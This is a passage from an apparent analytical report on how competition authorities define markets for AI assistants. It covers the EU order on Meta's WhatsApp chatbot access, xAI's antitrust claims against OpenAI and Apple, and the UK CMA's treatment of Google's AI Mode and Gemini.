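The European Commission had opened its own investigation earlier that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In February 2026 it told Meta that it was considering interim measures too. On 4 March Meta let rivals back in for a fee. In April the Commission said the fee had much the same effect as the ban and extended its case to Italy. Once the Commission takes on a case, national authorities can no longer apply the EU's rule on abuse of dominance to the same conduct, so the Italian authority closed its case (Radiocor, *Meta*, 8 June).

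The next day the Commission ordered Meta to restore access within five working days on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. It was only the second order for interim measures under the EU's 2003 regulation on enforcing competition law, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal and complained that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, as Chan reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

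Meta's complaint has some force against OpenAI, but much less against a start-up. The fee itself is hard for an outsider to judge. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called it "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no details. Temporary orders normally restore the last price that applied before a dispute, and the Commission did so here without deciding that zero is the right price for access.

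The tying theory is no longer prominent. The Commission describes its own case as concerning only rivals' access, though it adds that "all parts of the case" remain open. Neither authority had reached a final finding on either theory when the Commission issued its June order.

### The market for assistants

Both authorities worked with two markets. The first is apps that people use to communicate with friends and family, such as WhatsApp, Messenger and Telegram. Both treated Meta as dominant in this market, and the Commission put the start of that dominance at January 2023 at the latest.

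The second market is for the assistants, which the Commission calls general-purpose AI assistants. The Italian authority described them as AI services that answer general questions and can interact much as a virtual assistant does, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. Both authorities treated WhatsApp as a way to reach customers in a wider market, where Luzia on WhatsApp competes with ChatGPT on the web, rather than treating assistants inside messaging apps as a separate market.

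When the Italian authority opened the case, it had done little to test the boundaries of this market. It reasoned from what assistants do and how they work. Its figures on competition came from an American survey of 1,300 adults, in which 31% had used Meta AI and the same share had used ChatGPT. The survey ended in September 2024, before Meta AI was available in WhatsApp in Italy, so it is weak evidence about Italian users. The authority then stated that it could leave the definition of AI markets open.

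The authority did not need to decide at this stage whether AI search or companion apps belong in the same market as assistants. Under EU law, a company that is dominant in one market can break the law through the harm it does in another. The authority therefore had to show that Meta was dominant in messaging, that assistants were a separate market, and that Meta's conduct could damage competition in the assistant market. It did not have to work out Meta's share of that market.

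Price would have been little help in drawing the boundary anyway. Meta AI and the basic version of ChatGPT are free, so authorities can't run the hypothetical monopolist test with its usual small price rise. The Commission's 2024 guidance on market definition lets them look instead at a product's functions, evidence of switching, barriers to switching and intended use, though intended use is hard to apply to a product meant for almost everything.

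Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that people might use one agent for work, another for personal productivity and a third for entertainment. If he is right, an authority that defines the market again in a few years may find several markets where it now sees one.

### Is WhatsApp just one way in?

Critics say the authorities have given far too much weight to one channel. Meta called WhatsApp "marginal" as a way of distributing general-purpose chatbots, according to the Italian authority's December decision. Its evidence was substantial:

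- Gemini is on every Android phone, and 24 to 26 million Italians own one.
- ChatGPT has an agreement with Apple and was getting 981,000 app downloads a month in Italy.
- ChatGPT and Gemini together account for 98% of web traffic to AI chatbots.
- Gemini, Claude and Grok have never been on WhatsApp.
- The new terms affected fewer than ten of roughly 600,000 European business accounts that use the interface.

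ICLE, which is sceptical of much regulation in this area, makes the related point in its comments to regulators that newcomers spread quickly by building their assistants into many platforms. On that view, a newcomer should be able to survive losing one platform.

The authorities defined a wide market, which already includes ChatGPT's website and Gemini on Android. The objection would be very damaging if they had defined a market for assistants in messaging apps, because Meta could then have said that they had drawn the boundary around its own product. Because they chose the wider market, the critics' evidence bears instead on how much the loss of WhatsApp harms competition in it.

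OpenAI told the Italian authority that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that almost all of them used it only there. When OpenAI urged them to move to its app, very few did. When Elcano tried to move Luzia's users from WhatsApp to its own app in 2024, Luzia's monthly users fell by 50% to 60%. These companies wanted the order, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion, but Elcano's loss happened before the case began. Meta countered that more people now use Luzia in its own app than on WhatsApp. That suggests a small company can build another channel, though perhaps only after losing many of its users.

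Both Meta and OpenAI appear to have considered WhatsApp an important channel, which also weakens Meta's argument. Meta told investors that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of its other apps. An internal OpenAI document from June 2025 listed countering "Meta's distribution advantage" as one reason for being on WhatsApp.

The Italian authority had already answered the broader point in November. WhatsApp reaches more than half of Italy's population, it reasoned, and a newcomer that loses access while people are still choosing their first assistant may never catch up. Elcano added that the success of Gemini, Grok and Claude without WhatsApp proves little about small independent companies, which lack the large customer bases that Google and Microsoft have. Meta's list of alternatives has the same weakness, since a start-up can't put its assistant on every Android phone or count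 on an agreement with Apple. The Commission seems to share this concern. It said its order protects a market in which smaller players can still challenge large ones, and a month later it set binding terms for rival assistants on Android under the Digital Markets Act, according to *Reaching tipping point*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the full decision rejected Meta's arguments that access was unnecessary and that technical pressure justified the ban.

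The rivals' evidence could have supported the narrow market that the critics feared. If people who use ChatGPT on WhatsApp won't move to the ChatGPT app, the two may not be close substitutes, and OpenAI said its WhatsApp users saw the service as distinct from apps. An authority that accepted this could have found that the ban left Meta as the only seller in the market. Neither authority needed that finding, and the wide market was easier to defend.

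### What the market definition settled

The two market definitions gave the authorities grounds to treat Meta's conduct towards rival assistants as a possible abuse of dominance, but did not classify Meta AI under any other law. Under the Commission's order, the woman who was moving house could choose Luzia or ChatGPT instead of Meta AI to talk about her break-up on WhatsApp. The order does not require any of these assistants to remind her that she is talking to a machine, check her age, or respond properly if she mentions harming herself. Those duties depend on other laws with their own scope rules, and the order gives rival assistants the same access regardless of how careful they are.

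Even within competition law, the Commission's order may not help every provider that Meta's terms affected. Meta's October terms covered any provider whose main offering was AI, which seems to include a language tutor or a companion bot built on a large language model. As announced, the order restores access for general-purpose assistants, so a chatbot that does only one thing could remain banned.

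## xAI's lawsuit and the claimed market for AI chatbots

The Italian and European authorities didn't have to define the assistant market precisely, because their cases rested on Meta's dominance in messaging. But Elon Musk's companies are suing OpenAI for allegedly monopolising the market for AI chatbots, so they have to prove that such a market exists and that OpenAI dominates it.

X Corp., which runs the social network X, and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Apple and OpenAI in a federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on 25 August 2025. Elon Musk's SpaceX now owns both companies, and xAI has become SpaceXAI. In June 2024, Apple had announced that it would build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, where people can reach it through Siri. In their *Complaint* (2025), X Corp. and xAI call this arrangement exclusive. They argue that it gives ChatGPT a huge supply of iPhone users'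 prompts that Grok can't get, that OpenAI uses the prompts to improve its models, and that better models attract still more users. They also accuse Apple of favouring ChatGPT in its App Store and delaying its reviews of Grok. They want billions of dollars in damages and a court order to stop the conduct.

### The market xAI describes

The complaint alleges two markets. It claims that Apple has a 65% share of the smartphone market in the United States and that OpenAI has at least 80% of the market for "generative AI chatbots".

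By the plaintiffs' definition, a generative AI chatbot holds human-like conversations and writes new content in reply to a prompt, without relying on a script. It counts whether people reach it through a website, an app or a feature of their phone. They leave out several neighbouring products:

- image and video generators such as Midjourney, which can't answer questions
- coding assistants, which serve a single purpose
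- chatbots for one industry, such as healthcare, which cover only a narrow set of topics
- scripted chatbots, such as those that take orders or help with bank accounts
- search engines, which use different technology and can't plan a trip, teach someone to code or offer emotional support

Most of these exclusions rest on the plaintiffs' argument that people who use a chatbot want replies to the "entire spectrum of potential prompts", so a tool that handles only part of the spectrum is no substitute. But a specialised tool can limit the price of a general assistant without replacing all of it, if it draws away enough of the customers who mainly want that one thing. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to write code, for example, can move to Cursor even though it lacks ChatGPT's other uses.

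The plaintiffs claim that the market is the United States, or the whole world if the court rejects that. They argue for a US market on the grounds that Americans know American brands and that chatbots work best in the language most common in their training data. But the chatbot from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in January 2025, so neither barrier can be very high.

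As evidence, they cite an OpenAI strategy document that refers to an "AI chatbot space", and they quote ChatGPT's definition of generative AI chatbots. They also assert, in one sentence and without figures, that a single seller of all chatbots could charge slightly more without losing too many customers to search engines or other tools.

### What has happened in court

Apple and OpenAI asked the judge, Mark Pittman, to dismiss the case. Apple argued that the agreement was "expressly not exclusive" and that it had publicly said it intended to work with other chatbots, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). This doesn't quite contradict the complaint, since a contract can allow Apple to add other chatbots before it has added any.

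The Ars Technica article *OpenAI mocks Musk’s math in suit over iPhone/ChatGPT integration* describes how OpenAI challenged the plaintiffs' calculation. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, they divided 1.5 billion daily Siri requests by 2.7 billion daily chatbot prompts to get about 56%, which would be an enormous share of prompts for rivals to lose. But the integration works only on the latest iPhones and only for people who switch it on, and OpenAI can train on their data only if they also link a ChatGPT account. Many Siri requests are also for things like timers, which don't belong in a count of chatbot prompts, so the two figures measure different things.

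On 13 November 2025 Pittman refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that his order was not a judgment on the merits (BNN Bloomberg, *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*, 2025). He thought the issues better suited to summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a trial is needed (MLex, *Apple, OpenAI fail to get X Corp.’s US antitrust case dismissed*, 2025). A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the order gives the alleged market very little support.

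In January 2026 the plaintiffs asked for ChatGPT's source code, to show that Apple could also have integrated Grok. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2026) denied the request. The magistrate judge, Hal Ray, held that the case was about whether Apple and OpenAI had unlawfully kept Grok out of the iPhone, and that the code was irrelevant to that question. He added that the plaintiffs could find out in less intrusive ways whether integration was feasible. A competition court can handle a case about chatbots without knowing how they work, though a safety regulator might well want to look inside a model before deciding which rules apply to it.

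The plaintiffs dropped their claims against Apple in September 2026. *xAI dismisses its Apple claims* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed and that the monopolisation claims against OpenAI continue. OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the court found it irrelevant to the remaining case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A jury in Fort Worth will hear that case in March 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. No court has yet tested the claimed chatbot market, which matters more than the smartphone market now that Apple is out of the case.

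### Raising the price by a dollar

The sentence about prices in the complaint refers to the hypothetical monopolist test, the standard way to decide how wide a market is. It works like this:

1. Start with a narrow group of products, such as all generative AI chatbots.
2. Imagine that one company sells all of them.
3. Suppose that it raises the price by a small but significant amount, usually 5%, for a year or more, while the price of everything else stays the same.
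4. Estimate how many customers would leave the group. People who switch from one chatbot to another don't count, because the imagined company sells both.
5. If the company would make more money than before, the group is a market. If not, add the closest outside substitute and start again.

In step 5, the company earns more from each customer who stays and loses its whole profit on each one who goes. The critical loss is the share of customers whose departure would exactly cancel the gain:

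critical loss = price rise / (price rise + margin)

Both quantities are percentages of the original price, and the margin is what remains of the price after the cost of serving a customer.

In an invented example, every chatbot costs $20 a month and a subscriber costs $11 to serve, so the margin is $9, or 45%. A $1 price rise is 5%, so the critical loss is 5 / (5 + 45), or 10%. With 1,000 subscribers, the company makes $9,000 a month before the rise. If 100 of them leave, it still makes $9,000 from the other 900, at a margin of $10 each.

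How many would really leave depends on what they use the chatbot for. Suppose the subscribers divide like this:

| Main use | Subscribers | Share who would leave | Number who would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking things up | 500 | 25% | 125 |
| Writing | 300 | 4% | 12 |
| Coding | 200 | 4% | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 14.5% | 145 |

Many people who mostly look things up go back to a search engine. The total loss of 14.5% exceeds the critical loss of 10%, so the company's profit falls to $8,550. Chatbots as a whole are therefore too narrow a group to be a market, so the economist would add search engines and repeat the test.

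The result is the opposite for writers and coders alone. Only 20 of the 500 (4%) would leave, and profit on them would rise from $4,500 to $4,800. So chatbots sold to writers and coders are a market, provided that the company can charge those customers separately. If everyone pays the same price, raising it would also drive away the people who look things up, which helps protect writers from an increase. An AI company can partly separate its customers by selling a coding plan, but separating writers is harder because they use the same chat box as everyone else and many of them also look things up.

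The answer is sensitive to the top row. If 16% of the people who look things up left, the price rise would break even, and at 15% chatbots as a whole would be a market. So the dispute over search engines could depend on whether about a sixth or a quarter of this group would switch, and the complaint doesn't estimate that share. British regulators have collected some evidence on switching between search and assistants, but it concerns Google's position in Britain, not how ChatGPT's subscribers would respond to a one-dollar price rise.

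The $11 cost is also an average. Unlike most software, a chatbot costs the seller significantly more when a customer uses it heavily. If a coder costs $18 a month to serve, the margin is only 10% and the critical loss rises to 33%, because the company loses little when a coder leaves. If someone who asks a few questions a week costs $3 a month, the critical loss is less than 6%.

An economist would also check whether the numbers are consistent. If a $1 price increase drives away 145 subscribers, a $1 cut should attract about as many, and 1,145 subscribers at $8 each bring in $9,160. That is more than $9,000, so a company that knew its customers would already have cut its price. In a real case, this inconsistency would be a reason to doubt either the estimated loss of subscribers or the estimated margin.

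The test has a deeper problem when the defendant may already be a monopolist. A monopolist will have raised its price to the point where any further rise drives away too many customers, so the test will make almost anything look like a substitute. Economists call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the US Supreme Court held that du Pont, which made almost three-quarters of America's cellophane, had no monopoly because buyers could switch to other flexible wrapping. If they could, it was only because cellophane was already expensive. The test is safer for mergers, where the worry is that prices will rise from today's level. In xAI's case, the right starting point would be the price OpenAI would charge for ChatGPT if it faced proper competition, which nobody can observe.

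### Chatbots that cost nothing

Most people who use chatbots don't pay, so there is no price to raise in the usual test. The Meta case had the same problem. Introducing a charge of even a dollar a month doesn't solve it, because that is an infinite percentage increase, and many people who would accept slightly worse terms will leave a free service as soon as it asks for a card number.

The usual fix is to imagine a small but significant fall in quality. The company that owns every chatbot might show more adverts, cut the daily message limit, switch free users to a weaker model or collect more of their data. The same formula works if the amounts are in money. In the subscription example, the gain was $1 and the margin $9, so the critical loss was 1 / (1 + 9), again 10%. If a free user brings in 50 cents a month after costs and a weaker model saves 5 cents more, the critical loss is 5 / (5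 + 50), or about 9%.

Defining a market by whether a small drop in quality would be profitable has two problems in practice. First, quality has no standard unit, so there is no agreed meaning of "5% worse", and users disagree about what counts as worse. Some people prefer an assistant that remembers everything, while others see it as a privacy problem. Second, the test fails for businesses that lose money on free users. If a user costs 60 cents to serve and brings in 50, the company saves money when that user leaves. Making the product worse is then profitable no matter how many of these users leave, so any group of free chatbots that lose money on their users passes the test. The test ignores the company's reasons for keeping those users, mainly the hope that they will subscribe later.

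Courts have mostly looked for real events that resemble a price rise. In its suit against Google over search, the US government used a 2020 study in which Google found that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. The judge treated the study as evidence of monopoly power in his 2024 ruling. In the Federal Trade Commission's case against Meta, an economist working for Meta paid people to spend less time on Facebook and Instagram, which affects their choices much as charging them to use the apps would. The judge also considered what people did when Meta's apps or TikTok went down. Much of their time went to TikTok and YouTube, which the Commission had left out of its market. The Commission lost the case in November 2025.

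Similar evidence must exist for chatbots, because ChatGPT has had several long outages. Its users' behavior during those hours would support xAI's claimed market if they switched to Claude and Grok, but not if they went to Google's search page or just waited. Records from OpenAI and its rivals could probably show what users did far better than the strategy document does.

### Shoes, banks and office supplies

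American judges often decide what is in a market without a calculation, using a list of practical signs from *Brown Shoe*, a 1962 Supreme Court case about a merger of two shoe companies. The signs include whether the industry and the public regard the product as separate, whether it has distinctive characteristics and uses, and whether it has its own production facilities, customers, prices and specialised sellers. Judges also consider how sensitive customers are to price changes, which is part of the economist's question.

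The signs are mixed for chatbots. People talk about chatbots as a distinct product, and the ability to hold a conversation about anything is a peculiar characteristic. Subscriptions at around $20 a month look like distinct prices, although the basic versions are free, like search engines. The customers are hardly distinct, since nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT also uses search. The production facilities and sellers aren't distinct either, because Google runs its AI search features and its Gemini assistant on the same family of models. A plaintiff can usually find enough of these signs to support the market it prefers. They work best as a check on evidence about switching, and on their own they don't show whether customers would switch.

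A cluster market, which groups products that are not substitutes for each other, may suit chatbots better. For example, a heart bypass is no substitute for a hip operation, but American courts regularly analyse hospital mergers in a single market for inpatient care. They do so because the same hospitals compete for both kinds of patient under much the same conditions, so analysing each operation separately would give the same answer each time. Writing and coding formed a similar cluster in the worked example. A coder can't use an essay instead, but each group would lose 4% and would be a market on its own, so it does no harm to put them together.

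Grouping products into one market is less convenient when they face different competition. In 2016 a federal judge blocked the merger of Staples and Office Depot using a cluster of office supplies sold to large businesses. The cluster included pens and paper but excluded ink and toner, because other kinds of seller competed for those. Chatbots also face different competitors in most of their uses. They compete with search engines for looking things up, with Cursor for code, and with apps such as Character.AI for companionship. A judge who followed the Staples reasoning strictly might remove all three uses from the cluster, leaving only tasks such as drafting emails.

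Another reason to treat products as a cluster is that people want to buy them together. In 1963 the Supreme Court treated commercial banking as one market, covering current accounts, loans and other services, partly because customers preferred to get them from one bank. This is the best version of xAI's argument. xAI doesn't use the word "cluster" in its complaint, but it claims that users want replies to every kind of prompt, which is a claim about one-stop shopping. The woman who moved house had reasons to keep to one assistant, which already had the details of the flat, the sublet and the break-up.

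Whether enough people behave like her is an empirical question, and the answer may be changing. If most subscribers also pay for a separate coding tool and open a search engine several times a day, the cluster is weak. If Mark Zuckerberg is right that people will have different agents for work and entertainment, it would break up altogether.

### How large is ChatGPT's share?

The federal appeals court that covers Texas held in 1984, in a case about New Orleans hotels, that a company normally needs at least half of a market to be guilty of monopolising it. A smaller share can be enough for attempted monopolisation. So it matters whether OpenAI's share is 80% or 45%.

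X and xAI give several figures for ChatGPT's market share. An OpenAI executive testified that it had 85% of the American market in 2024. Its share of web usage was around 80%, or close to 90% on phones, and its share of spending in chatbot apps was above 90%. ChatGPT was far ahead on every measure, but these measures don't fit the market in the complaint very well. The plaintiffs' definition includes chatbots built into other products, and counts of web visits and app purchases largely miss Meta AI inside WhatsApp or Gemini inside Android.

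Newer figures are lower. The app-analytics firm Sensor Tower reportedly put ChatGPT's share near 46% in May 2026, but that figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 80% because different firms count different things.

Two firms have each tracked ChatGPT's share over time using a single measure. Similarweb estimates that ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot sites fell from about 87% in January 2025 to about 65% a year later. Apptopia estimates that its share of daily American users of chatbot apps fell from about 69% to about 45% over the same period. The firms' January 2025 figures differ by 18 points because they counted different things in different places. The drop of more than 20 points in each firm's own figures reflects a real change. ChatGPT's total use may still have grown if the market expanded.

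Market shares based on user counts make the leading chatbot look smaller when people use more than one, because each person is counted once per app. Imagine 100 people who all use ChatGPT every day, 60 of whom also use Gemini. Adding the two apps' daily users together gives 160, of which ChatGPT has 100, or about 63%. If each person sends ten prompts a day, and the 60 send one of those to Gemini, ChatGPT's share of prompts is 94%. Asking people which chatbots they have ever used narrows the gap further. In the American survey that the Italian authority cited, ChatGPT and Meta AI were level, in the same year for which the OpenAI executive put ChatGPT's share at 85%.

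Prompts are probably the best measure for xAI's theory of harm, because the complaint is about rivals losing the data and scale that prompts bring. A theory about prices would need to measure revenue instead. If the concern were one company shaping what people believe, time spent might be a better measure than either.

The newer figures also weaken xAI's claim that the arrangement with Apple was depriving Grok of users. Apptopia estimates that Grok's share of daily American app users rose from under 2% to about 15% in the year to January 2026. The plaintiffs can answer that Grok would have grown faster without the arrangement, which is possible but hard to prove.

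The date at which OpenAI's market power is measured also matters legally. In the Meta case, the judge held that the Federal Trade Commission had to show that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the decision, not just years earlier. A private plaintiff seeking damages can rely on the power a company had when it acted, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 remain useful to xAI. But an order to stop OpenAI's conduct is harder to justify if OpenAI is no longer dominant. The jury could reasonably find that OpenAI had a monopoly when the plaintiffs sued but no longer has one.

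### One product, several markets

The complaint puts Grok in the chatbot market but also describes it as a threat to the iPhone. Musk's companies want to build a "super app" that handles messages, payments, shopping and entertainment, and they argue that such an app would make it easier to give up an expensive phone. A product that poses this kind of threat can be central to a case about a market it isn't part of. In the Microsoft litigation, the appeals court in 2001 kept web browsers out of the market for operating systems but still held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly by suppressing them, because they might one day have made Windows less necessary.

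The same thing happened in September 2025, when the judge in the Google search case chose remedies. He found that chatbots had not replaced general search engines, but he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. Whether American competition law "covers" Gemini therefore depends on whether one looks at his market definition or his order.

Europe has a legal category that could deal with Apple's conduct without the regulator having to define a market. The Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can regulate, and Constantin argues that a phone maker favouring one chatbot in its own operating system falls within that category. The European Commission would still have to designate an assistant, which it has never done, although commercial broadcasters asked it in March 2026 to consider several, including Siri.

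xAI's definition would make a poor scope rule for a safety law, because it leaves out coding assistants, which a law against AI-assisted hacking would have every reason to cover. And if such a law covered only dominant companies, ChatGPT could, by Apptopia's numbers, have dropped out of it during 2025 without becoming any safer.

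## Google in Britain: AI Mode counted as search, Gemini not

xAI has to prove that a chatbot market exists before it can win anything. Britain's CMA can write rules for a large technology company without defining a market at all, once it has given the company strategic market status under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. It has proposed this for Microsoft's business software, but it used the power first on Google.

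On 10 October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search. It counted two of Google's generative AI features as search. AI Overviews are the summaries on the ordinary results page, and AI Mode is a tab in Google Search that answers questions at length. At least for now, the CMA left out Gemini, Google's assistant, which has its own app and website.

### Designating a company

The Act applies only to companies with a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The CMA then has nine months to establish three things:

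- The company carries out a digital activity linked to the UK.
- It has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, looking at least five years ahead.
- It has a position of strategic significance. It may be very large in the activity, many other firms may rely on it, or it may be able to extend its power to other activities or influence how other firms behave. Any one of these is enough.

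A designation lasts five years and doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law. It imposes no rules of conduct by itself. The CMA has to propose each "conduct requirement" separately, consult the public, and show that the rule is a proportionate way to secure fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. A mistake about scope therefore harms the company less than it would under a law whose duties apply at once.

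The term "digital activity" is new to this Act. Government advisers had warned in 2020 that formal market definition suits digital products badly because it forces a yes-or-no judgement about which firms are in the market. According to the CMA's final decision in the case, *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025), the regime doesn't use relevant markets. The CMA first looks at how the company offers its products and how people use them, then considers competitors when it assesses market power. A rival's product can therefore put competitive pressure on Google's search engine while that product, or Google's equivalent, stays outside the activity.

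Google met the other conditions easily, but deciding how to treat AI was harder. Google handled more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, while Bing, its largest traditional rival, had less than 5%. No traditional rival had gained much ground on it for at least fifteen years, and more than 200,000 British firms and other organisations had advertised on its search pages in 2024.

### Why AI Mode is inside

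The CMA described general search as a service that searches the web, sometimes along with other sources, to return information on any subject. Its list of Google products that fit this description covers Google Search and everything it returns, including AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Including both features caused little argument. They are deeply embedded in the systems that run Google Search, and Google agreed that they belong to it, telling the CMA that AI Overviews were "not a separable service". Nobody who replied to the CMA's consultations asked it to leave them out, and many publishers wanted them included.

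In its reply, Raptive called Google Search two products "tied together with a common interface", one that points people to web pages and one that answers them directly. Foxglove also replied that AI Overviews were in a separate product market, but still wanted the CMA to cover them. In a tying case, a court would have had to decide whether they were right, but here the CMA could cover the whole results page either way.

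The CMA left some products out of the designation because they don't cover "any subject". Google News, for example, draws only on news sources, so a search there for "Nike trainers" finds stories about Nike but no shops.

A description of this kind also continues to apply when the product changes. Google announced in May 2026 that it would build AI agents further into Search. The designation covers Google Search and all the information it returns, so the CMA doesn't need a new investigation each time Google adds such a feature.

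### Why Gemini is outside

When the CMA opened its investigation in January 2025, it proposed to include Gemini whenever the assistant used Google's search systems. Google had said publicly that Gemini "taps into" its search results. The CMA changed its mind as it learned how Gemini uses those results.

Gemini answers some prompts by "grounding" them, which means checking outside information to make the answer more accurate. The steps are roughly these:

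1. Gemini turns the user's prompt into a search query and sends it to Google Search.
2. Google Search ranks pages from its index and sends the results back.
3. Gemini adds the results to the other material it is working from.
4. The model writes a new answer, which may include links.

Google said Gemini uses Google Search for a minority of prompts. The CMA concluded that in these cases Gemini is a user of Google Search, much as a person is. The results Gemini receives are part of the designated activity, but what it does with them is not enough to bring the assistant into the designation. The CMA also accepted that Gemini can lead people to Google Search. In one of its tests, tapping "More" under a table in Gemini opened Google's results page. But Google's Chrome browser and smart speakers also lead people to Google Search, and the CMA didn't list them or Gemini.

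The technical distinction would have mattered less if people mainly used Gemini as a search engine. The CMA found that some people used assistants this way, but the overall proportion was "very low".

The technical argument is the weaker of the two, because AI Mode also uses a generative model to write answers with the help of Google's search results. If the woman who was moving house asked AI Mode about flats, the designation would cover the answer, but if she asked Gemini and it searched the web, the designation would cover only the search results Gemini received. She might not notice much difference. The stronger argument is that almost everyone opens AI Mode to look something up, while people open Gemini for many other reasons.

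### How much searching happens in assistants?

The CMA collected data on queries from Google and its rivals, and published most of the figures as ranges to protect commercial secrets. In June 2025, ChatGPT received between 1 and 2 billion queries in the UK. That was 10% to 15% of Google Search's total, up from less than 5% in December 2024. Gemini's queries, leaving out business users, were less than 1% of Google Search's.

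These totals include requests to write code or rewrite an email, which people would not usually type into a search engine. So the CMA also made a separate count that included only the assistant queries grounded in search results. On that measure, the assistants together handled less than 5% as many queries as Google, and Google's share of all queries stayed above 90% throughout the ten months to June 2025.

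ChatGPT's grounded queries make up an even smaller share, 0.5% to 1.5% of Google's volume. OpenAI grounded between 5% and 10% of its queries in June 2025, and ChatGPT's total volume is 10% to 15% of Google's.

Neither count measures substitution very well. The total is too high because it includes all the writing and coding prompts. The grounded count is probably too low because an assistant can often answer a factual question from its training. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to get candle wax out of a carpet has probably replaced a Google search, even if ChatGPT didn't search the web. One prompt can also replace several searches. If each grounded prompt replaced three, ChatGPT's 0.5% to 1.5% would become 1.5% to 4.5%. The true figure for ChatGPT could be almost anywhere between about 1% and 15%, a wide range for setting a boundary.

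The CMA's figures don't quite agree, either. In its discussion of Gemini, it put five assistants, including ChatGPT, at a combined 5% to 10% of Google's volume. That is less than its later figure for ChatGPT alone, possibly because the lower figure is older.

Survey results were similar. The CMA asked smartphone owners how they would look for a website, a product to buy, simple information and less simple information. For at least one of these tasks, 97% would most often use a traditional search engine, and 17% would most often use an AI assistant. Of all respondents, 17% used assistants frequently or most often for less simple information, but the share was only 5% to 9% for each of the other tasks.

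The CMA also commissioned interviews with people who already used assistants. They didn't always separate searching from writing. For example, a person might ask for a CV template and then for help filling it in. All of them still used search engines, often to check an answer or reach a website. The researchers deliberately left "search" undefined, so participants may have meant different things by it. The interviews are also weak evidence about people who don't use assistants.

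The evidence supports the CMA's view that Gemini was a minor search tool in mid-2025, but ChatGPT was growing fast. Its volume relative to Google's at least doubled in six months, and the share of its queries that it grounded rose from under 2% to over 5% in nine months. The Gemini figures are more than a year old.

The designation already covered AI Overviews, the most widely seen generative AI in the British data. Google showed them on more queries than ChatGPT received for all purposes. A rule limited to Google Search therefore reached far more AI answers than one limited to Gemini would have.

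### Objections from both sides

Google was content with Gemini's exclusion but objected to the CMA's plans for reviewing it. The CMA had suggested it might look again if more people used Gemini for search, if Gemini's uses changed, or if Google connected it more closely to its search systems. Google replied that it could not know when Gemini would come into scope if the list was open and third parties could add to it. It wanted the CMA to reconsider only if the key facts changed, for example if Google began to brand, provide and charge for Gemini together with Search and Gemini became the leading assistant.

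The CMA refused. It said that it had judged Gemini on the evidence as a whole and would do so again, and that Gemini wouldn't have to lead the assistant market to count as part of Google's search service. To provide some certainty, though, it promised to consult publicly before adding Gemini, which the Act doesn't require, and said that it would add only Gemini's uses for general search or search advertising. It would need a separate investigation to regulate Gemini as an assistant rather than as part of search.

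The CMA's position seems reasonable to me on the main point, because Google could stay out of scope under any fixed test by keeping one of the listed facts unchanged.

In its *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025), the Knight Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that Google could easily change several of the facts behind the exclusion if that suited it. Branding, web addresses and subscriptions are business decisions. The institute also objected to treating Gemini as an ordinary user of Google Search.

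The others who wanted Gemini included were mostly publishers, along with a group of competition academics. They argued that Gemini uses Google Search to answer questions and returns organised results, as a search engine does. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, saw the assistant as part of a plan to "leverage its dominance of search into dominance of AI", according to Press Gazette's *Google Search AI Overviews AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. The consumer group Which? was among those who agreed with the CMA.

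The CMA answered that it had already weighed Gemini's use of Google Search and that nobody had offered new evidence. It had a better answer to DMG's worry, because the Act lets it stop a designated company from using its power in one activity to gain an unfair advantage in another. It could therefore make rules that affect Gemini without calling Gemini a search engine. Google also objected that the CMA couldn't regulate a product it had just excluded, but the Act expressly allows the CMA to do so.

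Google made two arguments about AI that were in tension. It told the CMA that the regulator had underestimated fast-growing AI assistants as competitors, which would make Google's power in search look less secure. It also argued that Gemini was mainly for creating content and served a different demand from search. Both can be true, since ChatGPT may be a better substitute for Google Search than Gemini is. But as more people use assistants in place of search engines, it becomes harder to keep Gemini out of scope.

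### What publishers got

In June 2026, the CMA used its power to reach beyond search. Websites depend on Google's search traffic, so they can hardly block its crawler, the program that collects web pages. Google can then use those pages in its AI products too. Publishers complained that they couldn't appear in search results without also supplying content for the AI products.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, separates "search generative AI features", such as AI Overviews and AI Mode, from "broader generative AI services", such as Gemini. Some duties apply to both groups and others only to the search features:

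| Duty on Google | AI Overviews and AI Mode | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Let publishers withhold their search content from training and grounding | Yes | Yes |
| Explain how it uses that content | Yes | Yes |
| Let publishers withhold content from grounding page by page | Yes | Not required |
| Give publishers figures on how users engage with their content | Yes | Not required |
| Attribute content clearly and give users a way to reach it | Yes | Not required |

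Excluding Gemini therefore had a limited practical effect. A newspaper can keep its articles out of both Gemini and AI Mode. If it leaves them in, Google must take reasonable steps to credit it in AI Mode, but this rule creates no such duty for Gemini.

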